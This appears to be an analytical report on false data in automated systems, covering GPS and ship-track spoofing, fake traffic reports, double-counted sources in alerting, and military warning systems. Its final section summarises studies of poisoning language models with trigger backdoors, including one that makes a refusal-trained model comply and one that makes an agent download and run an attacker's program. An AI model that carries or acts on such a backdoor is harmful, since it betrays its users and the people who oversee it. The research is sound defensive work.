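Many modules rely on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so an error in that estimate can spread to object detection, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shifting the vehicle's position by less than a metre in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. In one case, the prediction software then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In a separate test, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both tests altered recorded data, so neither showed that someone could cause the same error from outside a moving car.

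Errors can also reach the controls through fewer steps than the ghost vehicle did. In the Pendleton crashes, which involved no attacker, a wrong altitude was enough to cause a crash because the software acted on it almost directly. An engineer assessing a drone should therefore look first for places where a reading can trigger an irreversible action with few steps in between.

Zhang and colleagues' graph leaves out attacks through vehicle networks and does not cover stealth systematically. It also excludes end-to-end driving, in which one trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, and systems built on large general-purpose models. Such designs may have no separate tracker or prediction module, so the graph's conditions for blocking or amplifying an error may not exist. The findings therefore do not automatically apply to these designs, though this difference alone does not make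 them more or less secure.

The graphs contain no probabilities either, so they can show a condition that an attacker must meet but not how often an attacker would meet it. Fifteen specialists reviewed the graphs, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The reviewers were informed but not very independent, because each assessed the graph for a paper that he or she had written or knew well.

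### Interference outside the laboratory

Research papers report what researchers achieved in their own tests. Satellite navigation also has extensive evidence from daily use, mainly because airliners record and report interference.

Most of this evidence concerns jamming and spoofing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in a guide excerpted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), defines jamming as emissions that interfere with a receiver's ability to find and follow satellite signals, without imitating them. Spoofing uses emissions that resemble satellite signals, and a receiver may follow them instead of the real ones or along with them. Spoofing can also leave the receiver with no usable position, as jamming does.

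Pilots usually notice jamming quickly because systems stop working. Spoofing, however, can move the displayed position without setting off a warning, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that in a significant number of cases, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ended, long enough for an airliner flying at 800 km/h to cover 400 kilometres.

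Organizations count interference in different ways. IATA collects automatic aircraft records of GPS losses through a programme with more than 300 operators. Latvia's air traffic service logs cases in its own airspace, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). Hunt gives the number of reports to Finland's transport agency and cites an estimate of flights affected worldwide by Benoit Figuet, who founded the company behind the tracking site GPSWise.

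| What the figures count | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights, IATA programme | 28.1 (2021), 39.9 (2023), 56.1 (2024) | 57.1 (provisional) | — |
| Cases in Latvian airspace | 26 (2022), 342 (2023), 820 (2024) | 1,276 | 379 (January–April) |
| Reports to the Finnish agency | — | 1,704 | 421 (January–February) |
| Flights affected per day, GPSWise | — | — | About 900 (April) |

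The recorded loss rate doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then rose by less than 2% in 2025. This small rise is weak evidence that the problem has levelled off, mainly because the programme does not yet measure spoofing separately. A receiver that follows a false signal may not register a loss, so spoofing could keep growing while the recorded rate stays flat. Operators may also still add events to the 2025 figure.

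In a summary of its annual safety report, IATA (2026) says that reported spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 71% a year, while reported jamming rose by 67%, or roughly 29% a year. Some of the difference could come from pilots learning to recognize spoofing, and the summary doesn't include the number of incidents behind the percentages.

The local trend is no longer upward everywhere. Latvia's total for the first four months of 2026 was 5% below the same period in 2025, but still many times higher than in 2022. Finland received about 210 reports a month in early 2026, up from an average of 142 in 2025, but two months are too few to establish a trend.

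The global figures also differ widely. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day, so 900 affected flights a day would be just under 1%. If IATA's recorded rate held for all those flights, there would be about 6,000 GPS losses a day. One flight can lose GPS several times, and the two programmes cover different aircraft and may use different thresholds, so it would be a mistake to combine their numbers into one trend.

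### Targets and bystanders

Very little of this interference seems to be aimed at airliners. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, circulated the findings of a 2024 industry workgroup that attributed nearly all spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts and found no direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from CANSO, which represents air traffic control providers, likewise says that civil operators are not direct targets but are affected when they fly over or near conflict zones.

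According to Hunt, the intended targets are typically drones and missiles, but interference became a problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Military jammers do not need the precision that makes a ghost vehicle difficult to create, because they only have to disrupt navigation across an area, which exposes every receiver in range. Counts of affected airliners therefore measure the side effects of electronic warfare and are a poor guide to how often someone steers a particular vehicle to a chosen place.

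The source and purpose of GPS interference are often hard to establish. In November 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS problems for about twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Air traffic control thought jamming was likely. One analysis placed a possible jammer at sea, 150 to 200 kilometres north of the island of Texel, and six Russian-flagged vessels were in the area. Investigators had not established whether any of them was responsible or whether the aircraft were the target.

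A false position spreads through an airliner's systems much as Zhang and colleagues describe for cars. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger an order to pull up even when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Clocks and weather radar can also go wrong. The aircraft broadcasts its position to others, so the error can reach them too. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for the European Union's aviation safety agency, Franklin (2026) stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable but that the crew's workload can rise sharply.

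Most affected flights cope with the interference. At 900 a day, it would affect about 330,000 flights a year, whereas IATA counted 51 airline accidents from all causes in 2025. Pilots can check the position against inertial instruments and ground beacons, and air traffic controllers can guide them by radar. But Ron Hay, who heads the international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt he feared that repeated false alarms could eventually make pilots distrust the terrain warning when it is right.

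The fallback for lost GPS is sometimes inadequate. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, where fog made a landing by beacon difficult. The aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin has since said that Russian air-defence missiles were responsible. Figuet agrees that interference was not the primary cause, but says it prevented the crew from landing where they had planned.

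In a second, less clear case, an air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The U.S. Department of the Interior's safety bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the preliminary accident report does not establish how much the jamming contributed, if at all.

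Drones have fewer ways to recover from interference. The U.S. Department of the Interior warns that interference can disable a drone's autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance and geofencing, which keeps it out of forbidden areas. It can also disable the function that returns the drone home when it loses contact with its operator. Jamming both the operator's radio link and the satellite signals may therefore disable both the operator's control and the automatic return.

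An operator cannot use the airline figures to estimate how often this will happen to a delivery drone. Satellite-band signals travel roughly in straight lines, so high-flying aircraft are exposed to more transmitters, as the RNT Foundation points out. The horizon is about 370 kilometres away for an airliner at 10,700 metres and 28 kilometres away for a drone at 60 metres, so the airliner is in view of about 180 times as much ground. A low-flying drone would escape most distant military jammers, but a small transmitter a street away could still affect it without appearing in the airline data.

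## False reports in public and commercial data feeds

A drone's camera and satellite antenna take measurements where the drone is. Many automated systems also act on reports that strangers or suppliers collect elsewhere, such as ship tracks, traffic speeds and news. An attacker in another country can falsify one of these reports.

| Feed | Who can write to it | Usual checks | How a false entry can reach a decision |
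|---|---|---|---|
| Ship tracks (AIS) | Ships, anyone with a suitable transmitter, people who supply data to tracking sites | Format, and sometimes whether the movement is physically possible | A screening program concludes that a tanker called at a port under sanctions |
| Aircraft positions (ADS-B) | Aircraft, anyone with a suitable transmitter, volunteers who run receivers | Comparison with radar, or between several receivers | A monitoring program reports an aircraft in closed airspace |
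| Traffic and map apps | Anyone with an account | Reports from other users | A route planner avoids a clear road |
| Satellite images | The company that takes or resells the image, and anyone who can change the scene on the ground | Time and place, and comparison with other images | An object detector counts decoys as vehicles |
| News and social media | Anyone with an account or a website | Editors at some outlets, little for most posts | A text program records an attack that never happened |

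### Ship tracks

Most large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, using the automatic identification system (AIS). The broadcasts help nearby ships avoid collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites also pick them up, and data companies turn them into tracks for customers such as banks, insurers and navies. Kessler and Zorri write in *AIS Spoofing* that AIS cannot authenticate the sender or check that a message is intact.

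A ship's reported position can be wrong even when its crew is honest. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that satellite interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships around Iran on 28 February 2026, and that some appeared to be at airports. A position at an airport is easy to reject, but in March the tracking company MarineTraffic found ships that seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that these tracks conflicted with the ships' reported headings, and that the energy analysts Kpler brought in extra monitoring to filter out such errors.

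Other operators falsify their own positions. According to Global Fishing Watch, which monitors activity at sea, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea in February 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away. The Insider's *Танкеры «теневого флота» в Черном море массово подделывают данные о своем местоположении*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, describes at least 12 sanctioned tankers that sent false, frozen coordinates while they travelled hundreds of kilometres. On 27 August 2026, one of them appeared near the Bosphorus and, at the same time, off the Turkish coast about 800 kilometres away. The tankers were apparently trying to avoid attack.

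Someone can also invent a track for a ship that has broadcast nothing. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that analysts first noticed this with sailing boats in the middle of the Atlantic. Shore antennas appeared to have received the boats' signals, although such antennas typically reach about 60 miles. The boats turned out to be entries in a simulated race. Someone had fed their positions into a public tracking site, and the data spread from there to other providers.

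In February 2021, AIS tracks showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked genuine at first. AIS messages contain more than the position and name that a ship's display shows, and analysts found a pattern in this fuller data that was specific to the false tracks. A search of a global database for the pattern found nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European, with matching tracks between August 2020 and July 2021.

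To test the pattern, the analysts compared tracks with satellite radar images taken at the same time, which reliably show ships longer than 50 metres. One false track put the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, where the image showed none of them. The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. They found no ship at the reported position on any suspect track they could check, but always found one when they checked the same ships' normal tracks.

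This is strong evidence for the 15. For the remaining 80 or so, the evidence is mostly the shared pattern, because no satellite was overhead at the right moment. The pattern may also be specific to one program, so the search could miss tracks forged with another. Global Fishing Watch doesn't know who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Only shore stations recorded them, never satellites, and a station in Poland logged one ship supposedly near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. This suggests that at least some of the positions entered through the network and were never sent as radio signals.

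In 2013 the security company Trend Micro showed that attackers could place invented ships on public tracking websites. Professional Mariner reported that industry analysts thought the company had exaggerated the danger. Their objection was reasonable for navigation, because an officer on the bridge can compare an AIS contact with the radar or look out of the window, and false entries on a website don't alter the radio messages between ships. A bank's screening program, however, may have no other source to check the feed against.

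In NewsInfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением*, Alex Fielding, who runs the data company Privateer, describes how spoofing moved a tanker's recorded position from Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, to Iran's Kharg Island. The tanker's bank transactions were then frozen for 45 days over possible sanctions violations. The account names neither the ship nor the bank, so it is an anecdote. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* also lists false compliance alerts among the effects of interference, though Windward sells ship-tracking services and has a commercial interest in the problem.

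Automated scoring would increase the number of decisions that depend on such data. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that two employees of Pole Star, which produces risk scores for ships, want the US Coast Guard to use commercial scores when it chooses targets each day. Pole Star rates 1,913 of 102,075 ships as high or very high risk. Suppose all 1,913 ratings are correct, but false positions cause just 1% of the other ships to be rated high risk too. The list would then include about 1,000 wrongly rated ships, more than a third of the total.

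About 70% of the spoofing incidents in Pole Star's data involve a fixed false position. The sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea used fixed positions, but MarineTraffic associates clusters of ships at a single point with ordinary jamming. A program that treats every fixed position as concealment would therefore penalize some ships that were victims of jamming.

### Aircraft, images and news

ADS-B is the aviation counterpart of AIS. An aircraft broadcasts its identity, altitude and position, and the standard message carries no digital signature. Volunteers with inexpensive receivers supply much of the data on public flight-tracking sites. A false position could come from an attacker's transmitter, a volunteer's computer or an aircraft whose satellite navigation receiver has accepted a false signal. Air traffic controllers can often compare the broadcast with radar, but a program that reads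 only the public site cannot. The site may be able to reject some forgeries by checking whether the signal reached several receivers at consistent times.

Far fewer people can falsify a satellite image than a ship track. An attacker would have to alter the image on the computers of the company that took it or of a reseller, or change the scene with decoys or camouflage. Images from the European Space Agency's satellites exposed the false warships because whoever forged the tracks had no control over those satellites. Images are a weaker check on ship tracks when a system gets both from one reseller, since an intruder there could change both.

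Anyone can post on social media, and a platform may check that an account belongs to a person without checking what the person writes. Programs that read news and social media usually reduce each item to a few fields, such as what happened, where and when. If a program discards the author's doubts, a rumour and an eyewitness report can end up as identical records.

### Simulated cars on traffic maps

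Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates traffic speed from the positions of its users' phones. Users can also report accidents and edit roads. In *Ghost Riders* (2018), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how simulated phones could affect the map. Security researchers call such false identities Sybils when one person controls many of them. The team ran its tests on empty roads, mostly in the small hours, and stopped if a real user came near.

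One slow simulated car was enough to make the map show a traffic jam on an empty road. This worked on all 18 roads tested in five US states and British Columbia. On a secluded Texas highway, 1,000 simulated cars run from one server kept a false jam on the map for an hour.

Where real drivers are present, the false cars have to outnumber them. Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze gave extra weight to whichever speed most cars reported. If three cars report 10 mph and one reports 30 mph, a plain average is 15 mph, but the formula they inferred gives about 11 mph. This weighting makes sense if each account is a separate driver, because it limits the influence of one person who has stopped at the roadside, but it helps an attacker who can run most of the accounts.

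Wang and colleagues couldn't ethically measure the effect on real drivers. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) instead simulated a day of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which used a navigation app. The app averaged reported speeds over the previous five minutes and sent each driver along the route that looked fastest. The researchers ran 54 attacks, covering six sets of target roads, three durations and three times of day.

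The false devices made up about 3% of the app's users across the city, but 76% of users on the targeted roads. Drivers whom they diverted took 20% longer on average over the part of the journey that changed. If that part normally took 10 minutes of a 30-minute trip, the driver would arrive two minutes late.

Results also varied by road and time of day. Drivers who entered the targeted roads anyway showed no clear change, and a few attacks during the morning rush reduced delays for diverted drivers. A single false car could divert a driver from an empty road, but busier roads required 4 to 12. The simulated app had no historical traffic data and no filter for false devices, so a commercial service might resist these attacks better.

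It is unclear how much defences have improved. Wang and colleagues say that their findings led to significant improvements at Waze. They also proposed that phones confirm one another's presence over short-range Wi-Fi, which a simulated car cannot do with a stranger's phone. Seven years later, Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had adopted a defence against Sybils, and they cited a successful attack on Google Maps from 2022. Companies might keep their defences secret, but the 2022 attack suggests that any defences in place had gaps.

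### From a false track to an alert

A hypothetical example shows how a false report can gain credibility as it moves through an intelligence system. A navy runs a program that watches for foreign warships in its waters. Someone uploads a fake track to a public site, showing a real frigate crossing into those waters.

Trend Micro's *A Security Evaluation of AIS* notes that online AIS providers collect and exchange data with one another, so a commercial supplier copies the track from the public site. The navy subscribes to both the site and the supplier. Its database now holds two records under different suppliers' names, and neither record shows that they have the same origin.

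Meanwhile, a blogger sees the track and writes in the local language that the frigate "has apparently crossed the line, according to a tracking site". The navy's software translates the post and shortens it to "frigate crossed the line", removing the blogger's doubt and the only clue to where the claim came from.

Next, the program uses names and identification numbers to work out which records concern the same ship, a step called entity matching. Public websites list the numbers that many warships use in AIS, so the forger has copied the right one. The program adds the false track to the frigate's file, next to years of genuine movements, and uses the ship's name to match the blog post to the same file. A correct match makes the forgery more convincing, because the frigate exists and was in the region last week.

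The program then counts three reports from three sources about a known ship, and the event's score passes the alert threshold. The duty officer receives a map with a clean line across the boundary and a note that three sources agree. The officer would have to open the original blog post and ask the supplier where it got its data to discover that all three reports come from one source, possibly while a patrol boat waits for orders.

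### Copies counted as confirmation

Bayes' rule shows how large the scoring error can be. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Say that frigates really cross the line in 1% of the cases the program examines, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A source reports a crossing in 80% of the cases where one happened and in 8% of the cases where none did. The ratio for one report is 0.8/0.08 = 10, and the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 9.2%.

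If three sources make their own observations and their errors are independent, the program can multiply their likelihood ratios to get 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The probability of a real crossing then rises to 91%.

With copies, this multiplication is a mistake. The correct ratio for the second report takes the first one as given:

P(second report | first report, crossing) / P(second report | first report, no crossing).

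A supplier that copies everything will repeat the first report whether or not it is true. The probability that the supplier repeats the report is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither a second copied report nor a third adds any evidence that the first is true.

Real suppliers may do some of their own checking. Suppose the second and third sources copy the first 90% of the time and check independently the other 10%. Each then repeats the claim with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if it is true and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.908 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for each is only about 1.08.

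| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 10 | 9.2% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 | 91.0% |
| One report and two exact copies | 10 | 9.2% |
| One report and two sources that copy it 90% of the time | 11.6 | 10.5% |

If a program that alerts at 90% counted the copies as independent reports, it would estimate a 91% probability and raise an alert, though the real probability is about 9%. Contrary evidence might not correct the error. Suppose a satellite image shows no ship at the spot, and such an image is 50 times as likely if the frigate never came as if it did. The program would lower its estimate to about 17%, which some navies might still want to investigate. If it had counted the copies as one report, its estimate would fall to 0.2%.

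Wang and colleagues found that false accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, without verification. Anyone who then compared the two apps would have seen them agree. False traffic jams did not carry over, so whether two feeds are independent can depend on the type of report.

Deliberate deception makes even the first report weaker evidence. The 8% in the example covers ordinary mistakes. If forgery raises the rate of false reports to 40% of the cases without a crossing, the ratio drops from 10 to 2, and one report raises the probability only to 2%. A program that learned its error rates in years without forgery will be overconfident when someone starts to forge tracks.

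### Military decision support and nuclear warning

Armed forces use public data because it covers places where they have no sensors of their own. Maven, for example, puts social media posts into the same system as classified intelligence. Whether a false post is dangerous in such a system depends on whether the system tracks which claims are based on that post.

On 18 and 19 June 2021, false AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed both ships still in port. Four days later, Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces say they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch argues that if Defender had kept its AIS off, a forger could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening moves. There is no sign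 that the Russian forces relied on AIS, and they presumably had radar.

This worry is most serious for nuclear weapons. For Avin and Amadae, nuclear deterrence's trusted computing base includes every system whose failure could prevent leaders from detecting an attack or ordering a response, or could allow an unauthorized launch. That can include satellites, intelligence systems and logistics that also serve conventional forces, and Avin and Amadae call these shared systems "entangled". Officials often don't regard entangled systems as nuclear, so these systems get less security scrutiny than the links that carry launch orders.

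Divided responsibility may make this worse. In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) says that too many duties for modernizing US nuclear command remain split among several organizations, although the head of US Strategic Command leads the enterprise. Hays is writing about modernization in general, but each organization might expect another to examine a shared commercial feed.

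Entanglement creates a second danger, even when no one believes false data. An attacker may tamper with a satellite that it thinks serves only conventional forces, and the country that owns the satellite may see this as an attack on its nuclear warning system. Avin and Amadae present this as a possible miscalculation and do not claim that it has happened.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI in use today as narrow tools for tasks such as monitoring, translation and predicting equipment failures. Missile warning relies on rule-based programs that use sensors in space or on the ground to identify launches and trajectories, then pass the results to human operators to validate.

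The closest thing to an outside feed in their account is Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. According to a 2021 press report, Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The report shows that commercial data reaches the command, but not that such data can trigger a missile warning.

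Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Hays also quotes a 2025 defence law under which AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The quoted passage mentions weapons, the validation of orders and human action in carrying them out. It doesn't mention the accuracy of the data behind a decision, though Strategic Command's commitment to human involvement in "informing" decisions arguably covers it. Writing about military systems generally, Mishra and Reiner expect that within four or five years AI will combine vast intelligence sources in real time and generate courses of action in seconds, while humans keep control of critical decisions.

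Hays adds that the move from analogue to digital equipment brings new weaknesses in cyberspace and the radio spectrum. Those weaknesses would exist even without AI.

A forged report in a public feed seems unlikely to start a nuclear war by directly triggering a launch warning, because core warning systems have dedicated sensors that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars detect echoes from the missile itself. A false ship track or social media post produces neither, and an attacker who fooled one type of sensor would still have to fool the other. People then assess the result. Avin and Amadae also acknowledge that a direct route from a public feed to a launch warning is hard to chart.

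The reply is weaker when false reports act indirectly, by changing how people interpret a real sensor fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault produces a warning that is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If officers think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, the warning raises it to 0.1%, and they would rightly suspect the equipment. If forged reports of warships and explosions have already persuaded them that the chance is one in 10,000, the same warning raises it to about 9%, even though the forgeries have not affected any sensor. How much weight officers actually give to the news is not public.

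## Corrupted training data and downloaded models

A forged ship track can mislead a program that reads it. If the track also ends up in the program's training data, it can affect decisions long after the feed's owner has deleted it. Data poisoning means altering training or reference data so that a model later behaves as the attacker wants.

A model starts as a large set of numbers with no useful values. Training software gives it an example, compares its output with the desired answer, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Language models are usually trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in billions of documents. Engineers choose the data and the procedure, but not the rules the model ends up following.

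An attacker could slip a few hundred pictures of vans with a yellow square on the roof, labelled as empty road, into the data that the delivery drone's engineers use to train a van detector. The detector would still learn what a van looks like from the ordinary pictures, but the easiest way to fit both groups of pictures is to treat the yellow square as a reason to report an empty road. It would then have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so tests on ordinary vans would find nothing wrong.

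Other poisoning just makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words among which the model is undecided at each step. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

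where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a standard smooth theory, a would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the mechanism that Halder and colleagues propose gives values below 2, which would make small doses more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. Even so, they had to corrupt a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do, and a general loss of quality shows up in routine tests. An attacker who wants to steer a system without being noticed would prefer a backdoor.

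### Where outsiders can write

| Route | Who can use it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Anyone who runs a website or can post a comment | The content, but not whether a developer collects it |
| Expired web domains | Anyone who buys the lapsed address | The image that a later download returns, but not its caption |
| Hired labellers | Contractors, and anyone who bribes or poses as one | Labels and sample answers |
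| Fleet uploads | Anyone who can change what the vehicles record | The scene, but usually not its label |
| Model repositories | Anyone who can upload a model | The whole model |

Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning web pages.

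An attacker who uses fleet uploads to corrupt training data doesn't directly control the labels. If someone parks a van with a yellow square under a delivery route, the drones will record it, but a careful labeller will still mark it as a van. The risk is greater if the company lets its current model label the new recordings, because a pattern that fools that model gets a wrong label, and the next model learns from it. This attack is hypothetical, but it would give an outsider some control over labels without any access to the company.

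### Expired domains

Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do so in practice. Many large image datasets were published as lists of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the images themselves. The content at an address could therefore change between indexing and download. If a domain's owner let the registration lapse, anyone could buy the domain and serve a different image under the old caption.

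LAION-400M, one of the ten datasets in the main study, listed about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. Another dataset, COYO-700M, took its maintainers nearly a year to compile, and some domains had lapsed by the day of its release. An attacker could have controlled 0.1% of its images that day for $1,000.

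Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. Their server returned only error messages, and in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of trials, a model trained on this copy misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

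The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who served advertisements. Six of the ten datasets later adopted the recommended check, in which the maintainer publishes a fingerprint of each image and the user's software rejects any file that doesn't match. The check also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. By April 2022, about 175 million LAION-400M images had changed noticeably since the dataset's release, so a strict check would have rejected at least 43% of the data.

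Wikipedia editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which are taken on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

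### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needed as a share of the training data. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number.

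The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, training three models for each combination, or 72 in all.

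Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to train the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce nonsense. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and the team counted an increase of 50 as success.

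The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study assumed, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. More clean text improves the model's ordinary predictions, but it includes few examples that would teach the model to write normally after the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

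The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and using 100 times as many clean examples made little difference.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

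### Follow-up studies in 2026

The 250-document study put the poison directly into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get there if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters that remove poor or non-English text. The overall chance is

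0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The actual rate could be lower, because the team posted nothing on real websites and many sites block automated comments. The estimated rate also depends on one developer's filters. Some developers now use a model to rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims, so the poison in the 250-document study might not survive it.

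*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour than Souly and colleagues had, and included the later training they had left out. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could already be on the company's own computers.

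With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With the rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The success rate for a single attempt could be much lower. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 7.9% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%, since 1 − (1 − 0.079)³² ≈ 0.93. But an agent that thousands of people use gets many attempts, and the attacker may need only one to succeed.

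These results required far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, though they were shorter than those in the earlier study. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how many poisoned documents it takes to teach a model a complicated behaviour.

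The two 2026 studies also found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked more often in larger models, rising from 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models lost more of this bias in fine-tuning. Poisoning raised their 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's chosen company by 19 percentage points, but after fine-tuning the increase was only 2.6 points.

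The difference between the attacks may explain this. A bias affects ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can correct it, but training on clean examples seldom changes a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Neither study tested this explanation, and both used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Models from a repository

Few organizations train a model from scratch. The drone's engineers would more likely download one from a public repository, where developers share trained models, and fine-tune it on their own footage. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, describes supply-chain attacks in which compromised model files spread to downstream users.

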